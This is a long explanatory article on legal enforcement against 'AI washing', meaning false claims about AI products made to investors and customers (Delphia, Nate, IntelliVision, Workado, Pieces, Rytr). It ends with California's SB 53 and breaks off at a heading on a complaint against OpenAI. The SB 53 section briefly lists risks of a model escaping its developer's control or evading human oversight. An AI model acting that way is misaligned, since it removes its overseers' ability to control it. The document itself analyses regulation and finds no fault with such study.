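Delphia, a Toronto firm, ran a robo-adviser, which uses software to manage customers' investments. It told customers they could share data such as their spending and social media activity, and that an algorithm would learn from everyone's data which shares to buy. From August 2019 it made this claim on its website, in a press release and in its brochure, a document that advisers file with the SEC and give to clients. The website later promised that the AI would spot companies about to succeed and invest "before anyone else".

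Delphia collected some client data between 2019 and 2023 but never fed any into its investment algorithms. SEC examiners noticed the claims while inspecting the firm and asked about them. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), Delphia admitted in July 2021 that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm that could use it.

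The firm corrected its brochure the next month but left the change out of the brochure's summary of material changes. In October 2021 it told the examiners that it would review all its marketing and correct any false statements about client data. It created a compliance manager's post and hired two outside consultants. But in emails in 2021 and 2022 it still told new clients that their data was helping to train the algorithm. It repeated the claim in a November 2022 press release and in a social media post that stayed up until 2023. The false statements stopped only in August 2023, two years after the admission.

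The SEC blamed the false claims on poor organisation at Delphia. The firm's advertising policies did not cover social media, and several employees and consultants reviewed its advertisements without clearly assigned responsibilities. Much the same thing had happened at DWS, where a reviewer's correction never reached the published interview. This explanation may be too generous to Delphia. Some people at the firm knew the truth, because it had told certain investors that it was not yet using client data as it had too little, and a false claim in a standard email to new clients is hard to overlook for a year. The SEC didn't need to decide whether the firm was careless or dishonest, because the provision it used required only negligence.

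In June 2022, eleven months after its admission to the examiners, Delphia announced a US$60 million funding round, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The $225,000 penalty was less than 0.4% of that sum. The SEC did not allege that Delphia had misled the backers in that round, and they may have known how little of the technology existed. Even so, a penalty of this size would matter little to a startup that needs an impressive AI product to attract capital.

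Global Predictions settled on similar terms, also without admitting or denying the findings. Its website advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts", which its technology did not include. It also claimed that its models outperformed the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34%, but could not produce documents to support this, according to Accounting Today's *SEC charges advisors over misleading AI claims*. The SEC's Marketing Rule, which governs investment advisers' advertisements, bans untrue statements of material fact. It also requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for believing they can substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks. The rule therefore covers claims that nobody has shown to be false, as the FTC's substantiation doctrine does.

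### Joonko, Kubient and Presto

Of these cases, Joonko's came closest to involving a prosocial claim. Its founder, Ilit Raz, sold its product as AI that helped employers hire candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC alleged that she raised at least $21 million by lying to investors about Joonko's customers, its revenue and the number of candidates on its platform. It did not accuse her of lying about whether the software made hiring fairer. An SEC official called the case "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Federal prosecutors in Manhattan also charged Raz, and by then the company was bankrupt, according to Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud*.

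Kubient sold software called KAI, which was supposed to detect when programs rather than people were viewing online advertisements. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey of AI-disclosure cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Kubient told investors when it went public that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented far more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data. The former chief executive pleaded guilty and went to prison, but prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud, so his sentence does not show the usual punishment for an exaggerated AI claim.

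Presto Automation's main product, Presto Voice, took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The SEC found that the company misled investors by saying the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders. Presto also failed to disclose that an early version ran on another company's speech-recognition technology. The securities lawyer Mayme Donohue notes that Presto's shares traded on the Nasdaq until September 2024. The company was in deep financial trouble by the time it settled, and it agreed to stop violating the law but paid nothing.

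Fines are a weak deterrent for companies like these. Presto had lost its listing, Joonko was bankrupt, and Nate would also collapse. A startup that expects to fail without new investors risks little by lying to them, because a failed company has no money left to pay a penalty. The prospect of prison, personal fines or a ban on running public companies can still deter its executives. In fiscal 2026, the SEC charged individuals in about two-thirds of its standalone cases (those that weren't follow-ups to earlier ones), according to WilmerHale.

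Sanctions can be larger when a company has money. Quinn Emanuel groups the AI cases with earlier technology frauds, including that of Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks. The SEC accused Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of misleading investors, partly with a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving but was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million, more than 300 times the combined penalties of Delphia and Global Predictions. Milton also faced criminal charges, but received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

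### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018. The company promised that its app would let people buy goods from any online shop with a single tap, while AI chose the size, entered the address and paid. Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention", except in unusual "edge cases". The indictment alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

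Nate had bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never worked consistently. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that showed Nate's automation rate, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a trade secret. He also allegedly had staff prioritize investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly for them. In autumn 2021, he had engineers build bots to handle some purchases, although he had told investors that Nate did not use "dumb bots".

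A news article questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. Saniger allegedly continued to tell investors that people handled only a few tasks, such as payment risks and edge cases. The company collapsed a year later. Saniger had raised more than $42 million, according to the SEC's litigation release, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). According to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025), he also sold some of his own shares to an investor, while Nate's backers lost tens of millions of dollars.

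If the allegations are true, the dashboard is the kind of evidence that the investors suing Boeing mostly lacked. It showed a number that contradicted Saniger's claims, and his efforts to hide it suggest that he knew they were false. His claim to investors that Nate had a "success" rate of 93% to 97% is easier to defend, because it could have been accurate if it meant the share of orders that went through, whether AI or people completed them. Prosecutors could answer that this was a half-truth, because an investor who had just heard that the app ran without people would take it for the AI's success rate.

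Saniger, who holds Spanish and US citizenship, waived extradition, pleaded not guilty and was released on a $250,000 bond. Each of his two criminal counts carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The criminal court set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain. Its first conference was due in June 2026. The SEC is asking the court to make him return his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

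Quinn Emanuel called Nate the first AI-disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement. Later, in August 2026, a jury in a nine-day trial found Brent Kovar guilty of taking about $24 million from at least 400 people, according to *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud* (Faridi, 2026). Kovar had told customers of his Las Vegas company, Profit Connect, that AI software invested their money. Prosecutors described the business as a classic Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His case tested little, because he would have been guilty whatever software he owned. Nate had a real app, real customers and a team trying to build the AI, so its case raises the harder question of how far a founder may describe a hoped-for product as a working one.

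### Shareholders' lawsuits over AI claims

Investors also bring their own suits. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) reports that Stanford Law School's database of securities class actions contained 53 AI-related suits by the middle of 2025. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that analyses the data with Stanford, counted 7 new suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The category is wider than AI washing because it covers companies that develop AI, supply products for it or use it in their business. Part of the growth may reflect how many companies now talk about AI.

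Shareholders of Upstart, an online lender, alleged that the company had exaggerated the abilities of the AI model it used to judge borrowers. In 2023, a federal judge in Ohio let them proceed with claims based on statements that the model had a significant advantage over traditional credit scores, because such a comparison can be checked. He dismissed the claims based on vaguer praise of the model, which he considered puffery. Courts had drawn the same distinction in cases about railway safety and codes of ethics.

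Class actions do little for investors in private startups such as Delphia, Joonko and Nate, whose shares had no public market to support the presumption of reliance. Venture capital firms can sue a founder individually, but they may recover little once the company has collapsed.

### Whether enforcement is rising or falling

Whether enforcement is growing depends on which cases one counts. The SEC brought the Delphia, Global Predictions, Joonko, Kubient and Presto cases in Gary Gensler's last ten months as chair, and filed the Nate case in April 2025, after he had left. Quinn Emanuel's survey of June 2026 lists no later SEC case over a company's claims about its AI. The survey leaves out Presto, so it may have missed others, but it gives little sign of growth. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn indicted officers of a company that claimed to provide AI-driven business automation,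 accusing them of misleading statements about its finances.

The SEC still pursues outright scams that use AI as bait. In autumn 2026 it sued two shell companies that allegedly impersonated advisers from well-known firms, lured more than 300 people into a fake AI trading platform and took $12.5 million (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*). Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reported that small investors lost more than $15 million to fake AI stock-trading schemes. These cases fit the current leadership's preference for pursuing fraud against ordinary investors, but they are little guide to how the agency would treat a real company that exaggerates a real product.

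The SEC still has the means to bring such cases. In February 2025 it replaced its crypto and cyber unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose remit includes fraud involving AI. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists AI washing among the unit's concerns. Donohue reports that SEC staff wrote to companies in 2025 to ask how they had developed and tested their AI and how much they relied on outside suppliers. The agency's examiners also planned to check in fiscal 2026 whether firms' AI claims were accurate. Nicodemus's *By creating a new AI and exams position* (2026) suggests that a new SEC post might lead to more enforcement of the Marketing Rule.

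In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that he spoke as investors worried that AI companies were inflating a bubble through circular deals with one another. Woodcock wants investors to have accurate information about material risks. Those could include the danger of a harmful model, though the worries that prompted the interview were financial.

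### From capability to safety

Suppose an AI developer tells investors that its monitoring system blocks 95% of dangerous requests, while an internal dashboard shows that it blocks almost none. The SEC could bring almost the same case as it did in Nate, because the statement is precise and the executives can see the company's own figure contradicting it. The SEC would not need a new law, since Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a) apply to false statements of material fact on any subject.

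The SEC would, however, have to show that a reasonable investor would care about the false claim. This was easy in Nate's case, because automation was the one feature that set it apart from other shopping apps. But investors may see an AI developer's safety tests as a cost, and some might welcome a company that spent less on them. The SEC's argument would be stronger if business customers demand safety tests before signing a contract, or if a dangerous model could lead to ruinous lawsuits. The safety of Vale's dams was material to investors partly because a collapse would be so expensive. A developer that has told investors its technology could cause a catastrophe would also struggle to argue that its precautions were immaterial.

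Velikodny (2026), in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, wants the SEC to treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as automatically material, and compares AI washing with Vale's claims about its dams. His proposal would remove the difficulty of proving that safety claims are material, but it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's total-mix test of materiality. The SEC's settlements give the proposal little support, since no court had to rule on materiality in any of them.

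Safety is also harder to measure than automation. Either the software or a person in the Philippines completed each purchase, but whether a model is dangerous is often a matter of opinion. The SEC would therefore have a better chance of winning a case over a statement about what the company did, such as how many models it tested.

Someone must also find the contradiction. Delphia's false claims came to light because the SEC can inspect registered investment advisers and question them about their advertisements. The SEC can't routinely inspect AI developers in this way. It can investigate one that sells securities, but it needs a reason to start. An investor in Nate could have placed an order and asked who completed it, but investors have no similar way to check a developer's claims about its internal safety tests.

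## IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces: claims that an AI product is fair or accurate

IntelliVision, a Californian company, advertised its face-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" while a US government laboratory published test results online that showed otherwise. Anyone could look up these results, whereas investors could not see Nate's dashboard. From 2024 onwards, the FTC sued IntelliVision and several other sellers of AI products, and Texas pursued a company whose software drafts medical notes.

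IntelliVision supplied its software for products such as a home security system that users unlock by scanning their faces. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, quotes claims that the company made on its website from late 2018. IntelliVision wrote that it had trained the software on "millions of faces" and that no photo or video could fool it. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

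In 2019, 2022 and 2023, the company had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software. NIST found that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, at least 100 other algorithms did better at recognising that two images showed the same person. IntelliVision had no tests of its own to support its claims about bias. The "millions of faces" were images of about 100,000 people, plus variants the company had generated from those images. NIST's tests could not have revealed how few people the training images showed, because they measured only the software's performance.

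### What "zero bias" promises

Face-recognition software can accept the wrong person or reject the right one. The FTC treated unequal rates of these errors across sexes and ethnic groups as evidence of bias, but people disagree about what "bias" means. Others might judge it by whether the developers meant to discriminate, or by how hard they tried to avoid disparities.

Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to choose between these definitions. He supported the case because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, and so had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. By the same reasoning, a developer that calls its model "safe" without explanation cannot pick the definition that is easiest to prove after the FTC asks for evidence. It could reduce the risk by stating in the advertisement which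 danger it tested for, how it tested and what it found.

All five commissioners approved the settlement, which the FTC made final in January 2025. IntelliVision may not misrepresent its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and it needs competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker, and the FTC puts the maximum penalty at $51,744 per breach. The company paid nothing for more than five years of false advertising. The FTC had no earlier ruling about unbiased software to base a penalty on, though it had one for rayon sold as bamboo.

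### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised an accuracy of 98.3% and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. A wrong result can have serious consequences, for example if a teacher relies on it to accuse a student of cheating.

Students in Norway built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado claimed that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and it sold the tool mainly to people checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It ran no tests on such text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company took its accuracy figure from the students' results for academic writing.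 Firestone had made a similar mistake when it tested its tires on one wet surface and advertised how they stopped on roads in general.

The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When it announced the case, the FTC gave 53% as the tool's overall accuracy and compared it to a coin toss. This was unfair to Workado, because the 53% covered only AI-written texts. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of the human texts as AI-written, while this model would have flagged about 4%. But the model missed nearly half of the AI-written texts, and the results don't support an accuracy of 98.3% for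 the texts that Workado's customers submitted.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations (*In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, 2025). The FTC finalized the order in August 2025. The company must have reliable evidence for any claim about its detectors' effectiveness, retain that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. It did not have to pay a penalty or refunds.

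### Evolv and DoNotPay

Evolv advertised that its AI-based weapons scanners, which it sells to schools and other venues, would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC sued in November 2024, alleging that the scanners at one school had missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. A seller can make either kind of error rare by accepting more of the other, so a claim to have solved both needs evidence from a single sensitivity setting. Evolv settled without paying a penalty, but it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Unlike IntelliVision's order, this remedy cost the company future income.

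DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The claim lacked substantiation whether or not the chatbot gave bad legal advice, so the agency did not need to prove that it did. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. A company can agree to pay in a settlement even where the FTC would struggle to win money in court.

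The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply, a group of actions against five companies. Three of the others sold deceptive business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The fifth was Rytr, whose case led the commissioners to disagree about what the law against deception covers.

### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. Such software can hallucinate, meaning that it writes something false or misleading as if it were fact. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a rate below 0.001% for hallucinations it classed as "critical" and below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate, for "severe"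 ones.

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patients' data to Pieces in real time. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) that the company's advertised error rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. He did not publish his own error rate or explain how his office had tested the company's, so outsiders cannot judge how far off the advertised rates were.

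The settlement terms suggest that part of the problem was what the rate meant. Pieces had developed its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity. Suppose a summary wrongly states that a patient is allergic to penicillin. One assessor might call this severe because the patient could miss the best treatment, while another might call it minor because a nurse would probably notice. A company can therefore lower its rate by narrowing its definition of "severe", even if its software hasn't improved.

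A rate this low is also hard to prove. If someone checks a random sample of summaries against patients' records and finds no severe errors, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below three divided by the number checked. Supporting a claim of less than 1 per 100,000 would therefore require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, but only those that somebody had checked could support the claim.

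In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) claimed a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% and said it guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract. That limit was 100 times the one it later advertised. Over 5.4 million summaries, the earlier limit would allow up to 5,400 severe errors and the later one up to 54. The guarantee made the claim more credible, but only if hospitals could detect the errors and agree with Pieces on which were severe.

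The settlement took the form of an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the parties filed in court in late August 2024, according to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. When Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Alternatively, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces must also give its customers documents that explain:

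- the data and models it used to train the product
- the product's intended purpose, and the training staff need to use it properly
- known or reasonably knowable risks, including injury from inaccurate outputs
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely

These duties last five years. Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) points out. The assurance does make a second case easier for the state, because failure to comply with an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Section 17.58*. That evidence is enough to prove the case unless the company rebuts it. Hospitals keep whatever right they had to sue.

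Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that its hallucination rate was accurate and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to the company, the agreement concerned only that rate and did not mention safety. Pieces also argued that the industry had no shared system for classifying such errors by risk. This explains why it created its own, but it also meant that hospitals needed an explanation of the figure. The point about safety is weak, since the agreement requires Pieces to disclose risks of physical injury. Its complaint about the press release is stronger, because Paxton announced that Pieces "made deceptive claims" when his office had neither proved this in court nor published its evidence.

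The case does not seem to have hurt Pieces much. About a week before Paxton's announcement, the company revealed a $25 million investment, with two hospital groups taking part. The hospital groups may already have known about the settlement. Another health technology company, Smarter Technologies, bought Pieces in 2025, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*.

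### Rytr and liability for a tool

Rytr sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). One of them produced customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC alleged that this tool gave subscribers the means to deceive others, and that selling it was an unfair practice because it would probably fill the market with fake reviews. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of lying about the tool.

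In December 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to approve a settlement that banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews. The Democratic majority's main evidence was that a few subscribers had used Rytr's tool to generate tens of thousands of reviews, some of them within a single month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. No honest customer has that many purchases to review, and the FTC concluded that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

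Ferguson and his fellow Republican Melissa Holyoak dissented. They pointed out that people could use the tool to draft truthful reviews of things they had bought, as *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* explains. Holyoak added that the FTC had no evidence that subscribers had posted any of the drafts. The dissenters also argued that deception requires a false or misleading representation by the company itself. They warned that without that limit, the FTC's theory could cover pencils, paper and word processors, according to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) objects that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject.

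The dissenters were right that this charge went further than the similar one against Volkswagen. Volkswagen gave its dealers advertisements that were already false, while Rytr's customers decided what to do with each draft. The majority had a better case on unfairness, which does not require a false statement. The pencil comparison does not fit subscribers who produced reviews by the thousand. But the FTC could have sought a limit on reviews per customer, which would have stopped these subscribers without banning honest uses.

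The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. President Trump had made Ferguson its chairman that January, and in July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that they concluded the conduct alleged against Rytr did not break the law and the order gave consumers no benefit. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the agency objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

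### The FTC's position in late 2026

As of late 2026, the FTC still appears to hold the position it announced with the Rytr decision. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes its promise to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". The agency no longer treats a general-purpose writing tool as unlawful merely because customers might misuse it.

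This change does little to protect a company that makes false claims about its own product. Ferguson voted for the IntelliVision settlement as a commissioner, and the FTC approved the Workado order unanimously under his leadership. Chris Mufarrige, the consumer protection director who announced the Workado case, argued that misleading AI claims harm honest competitors. That argument is also consistent with the administration's support for AI innovation.

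Suppose an AI developer sells a model that can write convincing phishing emails. Under its current approach, the FTC would probably not bring a case against the developer just because criminals use the model. But if the developer advertised that the model refuses all such requests when its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could bring a case much like the one against Workado. It could order the developer to stop making the claim, but might not require any payment. States can set their own priorities, as California and Florida did when they sued OpenAI in 2026.

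### Whether AI claims change what users expect

The FTC presumes that an express claim matters to buyers, so it does not need an experiment to show that AI claims influence people. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested whether they do, using an ordinary computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets of different sizes and distances under three conditions, in varying order. In one condition, they knew that the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed that AI was predicting and correcting their movements. In the third, they believed that the AI was also using signals from a sensor on their left hand. Both kinds of AI were fake, and the mouse and its settings never changed.

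The task relies on Fitts' law, a well-tested formula for how much longer people take to hit a target when it is smaller or further away. Researchers can use it to combine speed and accuracy into one score, measured in bits per second.

| Average result | Ordinary mouse | Fake predictive AI | Fake AI with sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance, before the task (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
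| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |
| Usability rating, after the task (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The participants expected to do much better with the supposed AI, but they did not. Their usability ratings did not improve either. They rated the version with the sensor lower, but the difference was not statistically significant in the test best suited to the data.

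The study shows that a false AI claim can raise expectations even of a very familiar device. It is weaker evidence about advertising in shops, because the researchers backed an elaborate story with a staged connection error and a sensor that measured nothing. They also asked participants to compare the conditions just after describing the AI, which may have hinted at the expected answer. The sample was small and mostly students in technical subjects, and nobody had to decide whether to buy the mouse.

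In interviews afterwards, several participants described the fake predictive AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick. If ordinary users are as easily satisfied, their complaints are unlikely to expose a false claim. The published evidence against IntelliVision and Workado came from people who measured error rates.

Even customers who learn that a company falsely claimed to use AI may not punish it. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine a health insurer that covered less of their costs than they had expected. The insurer claimed either to use AI or not to, and participants then learned whether the claim was true. They rated an insurer that falsely claimed to use AI at 2.44 out of 7 and one that truthfully claimed it at 2.49, a difference that could easily be chance. An insurer that falsely denied using AI scored 2.12, compared with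 3.39 for one whose denial was true.

The choice of a health insurer probably affected this result. Many people dislike the idea of AI deciding their coverage, so some may have been relieved to learn that the insurer had exaggerated. Buyers of Workado's detector, who paid for the AI itself, would have had more reason to feel cheated.

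## California's SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's published rules required. The group relied on SB 53, a California law that had taken effect on 1 January. The FTC and Texas had used general consumer law against sellers of AI products, but SB 53 deals specifically with what the developers of the most powerful models say about catastrophic risk. It requires the largest of them to follow the safety rules they publish.

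### Who must publish a framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

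A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the document in which it states how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

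- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its precautions, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these, so a developer could apparently write that it reviews each model informally and seldom hires outside assessors.

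The words "comply with" then require the developer to do whatever it wrote. A developer that publishes a safety procedure and later fails to follow it has broken the law even if it meant to follow it. By contrast, sincerity is often a defence when a company breaks a promise to investors.

The developer can, however, change the procedure. It must review its framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It needs nobody's approval and may act on the change before publishing it. A developer that is about to miss one of its own safety requirements can therefore drop the requirement and publish the justification afterwards, risking criticism but no penalty.

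Each new model also needs a transparency report. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can do this in a system card, the document that AI companies usually publish with a new model. It may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years.

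### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

Consumer and securities law depend on who hears a statement, but neither ban does. An executive who misdescribes a biological-weapons test to a senator or a newspaper could break SB 53 even if nobody bought anything. Kasky had to argue that Nike's press releases were aimed at shoppers, but California would not have to make that argument to enforce SB 53.

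SB 53 does not require proof of knowledge or recklessness, but the First Amendment might. A developer that faced a penalty over testimony or a newspaper article could therefore argue, as Nike did, that it was taking part in public debate.

SB 53 covers a narrow range of subjects. A false claim that a chatbot is unbiased or suitable for teenagers falls outside it because the claim does not concern catastrophic risk. California would have to challenge such a claim under the UCL or another general law.

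The bans also exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption does not cover an executive who sincerely believes an absurd claim, because the claim is unreasonable, or one who makes a plausible claim while hiding contrary test results, because that is not good faith. The standard is close to negligence, which is easier to prove than scienter but more than the FTC has to show. The exemption mainly protects developers where the science is unsettled. If a developer tests a model competently and reports that it found no dangerous biological knowledge, it does not become liable if somebody later finds some.

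The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Violations include false statements, missing or inadequate documents, unreported incidents, and failure to follow one's own framework. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company repeats a false sentence in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the attorney general could count three violations, while the company would argue that there was only one.

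The penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that lies about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53 but faces no penalty under it. The attorney general could try suing under the UCL's ban on unlawful practices, because SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

### What lawmakers removed

The final amendments to SB 53 weakened it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers made these changes after the technology industry lobbied them. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the main concessions.

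| Provision | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| False statements made reasonably and in good faith | Banned | Exempt |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used only internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services |

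The good-faith exception probably did the least damage, since a deliberate lie about a test result is still illegal. The loss of audits matters more, because an auditor with access to a developer's files could have checked its claims against them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that, even with the reduced penalty, a company could pay $1 million for a "possible paperwork error", and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The objection is weak, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount must reflect the severity of the violation. SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties when a model caused harm. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum would have been around $10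 million or more.

### Protection for employees

With no auditor, the attorney general will often need an employee to reveal that a safety claim is false. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which the law defines. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to silence them. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause for the report and make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate or correct the problem.

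Large developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to make reports anonymously. They must send the employee who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

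These rules do not cover a marketing employee who knows that a safety claim is false, although an older, more general California law protects employees who report violations to the government. They also leave out contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this excludes auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to a campaign group or a journalist, which is how Nike's factory audit became public. It offers no reward, unlike the SEC's programme.

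### The accusation against OpenAI

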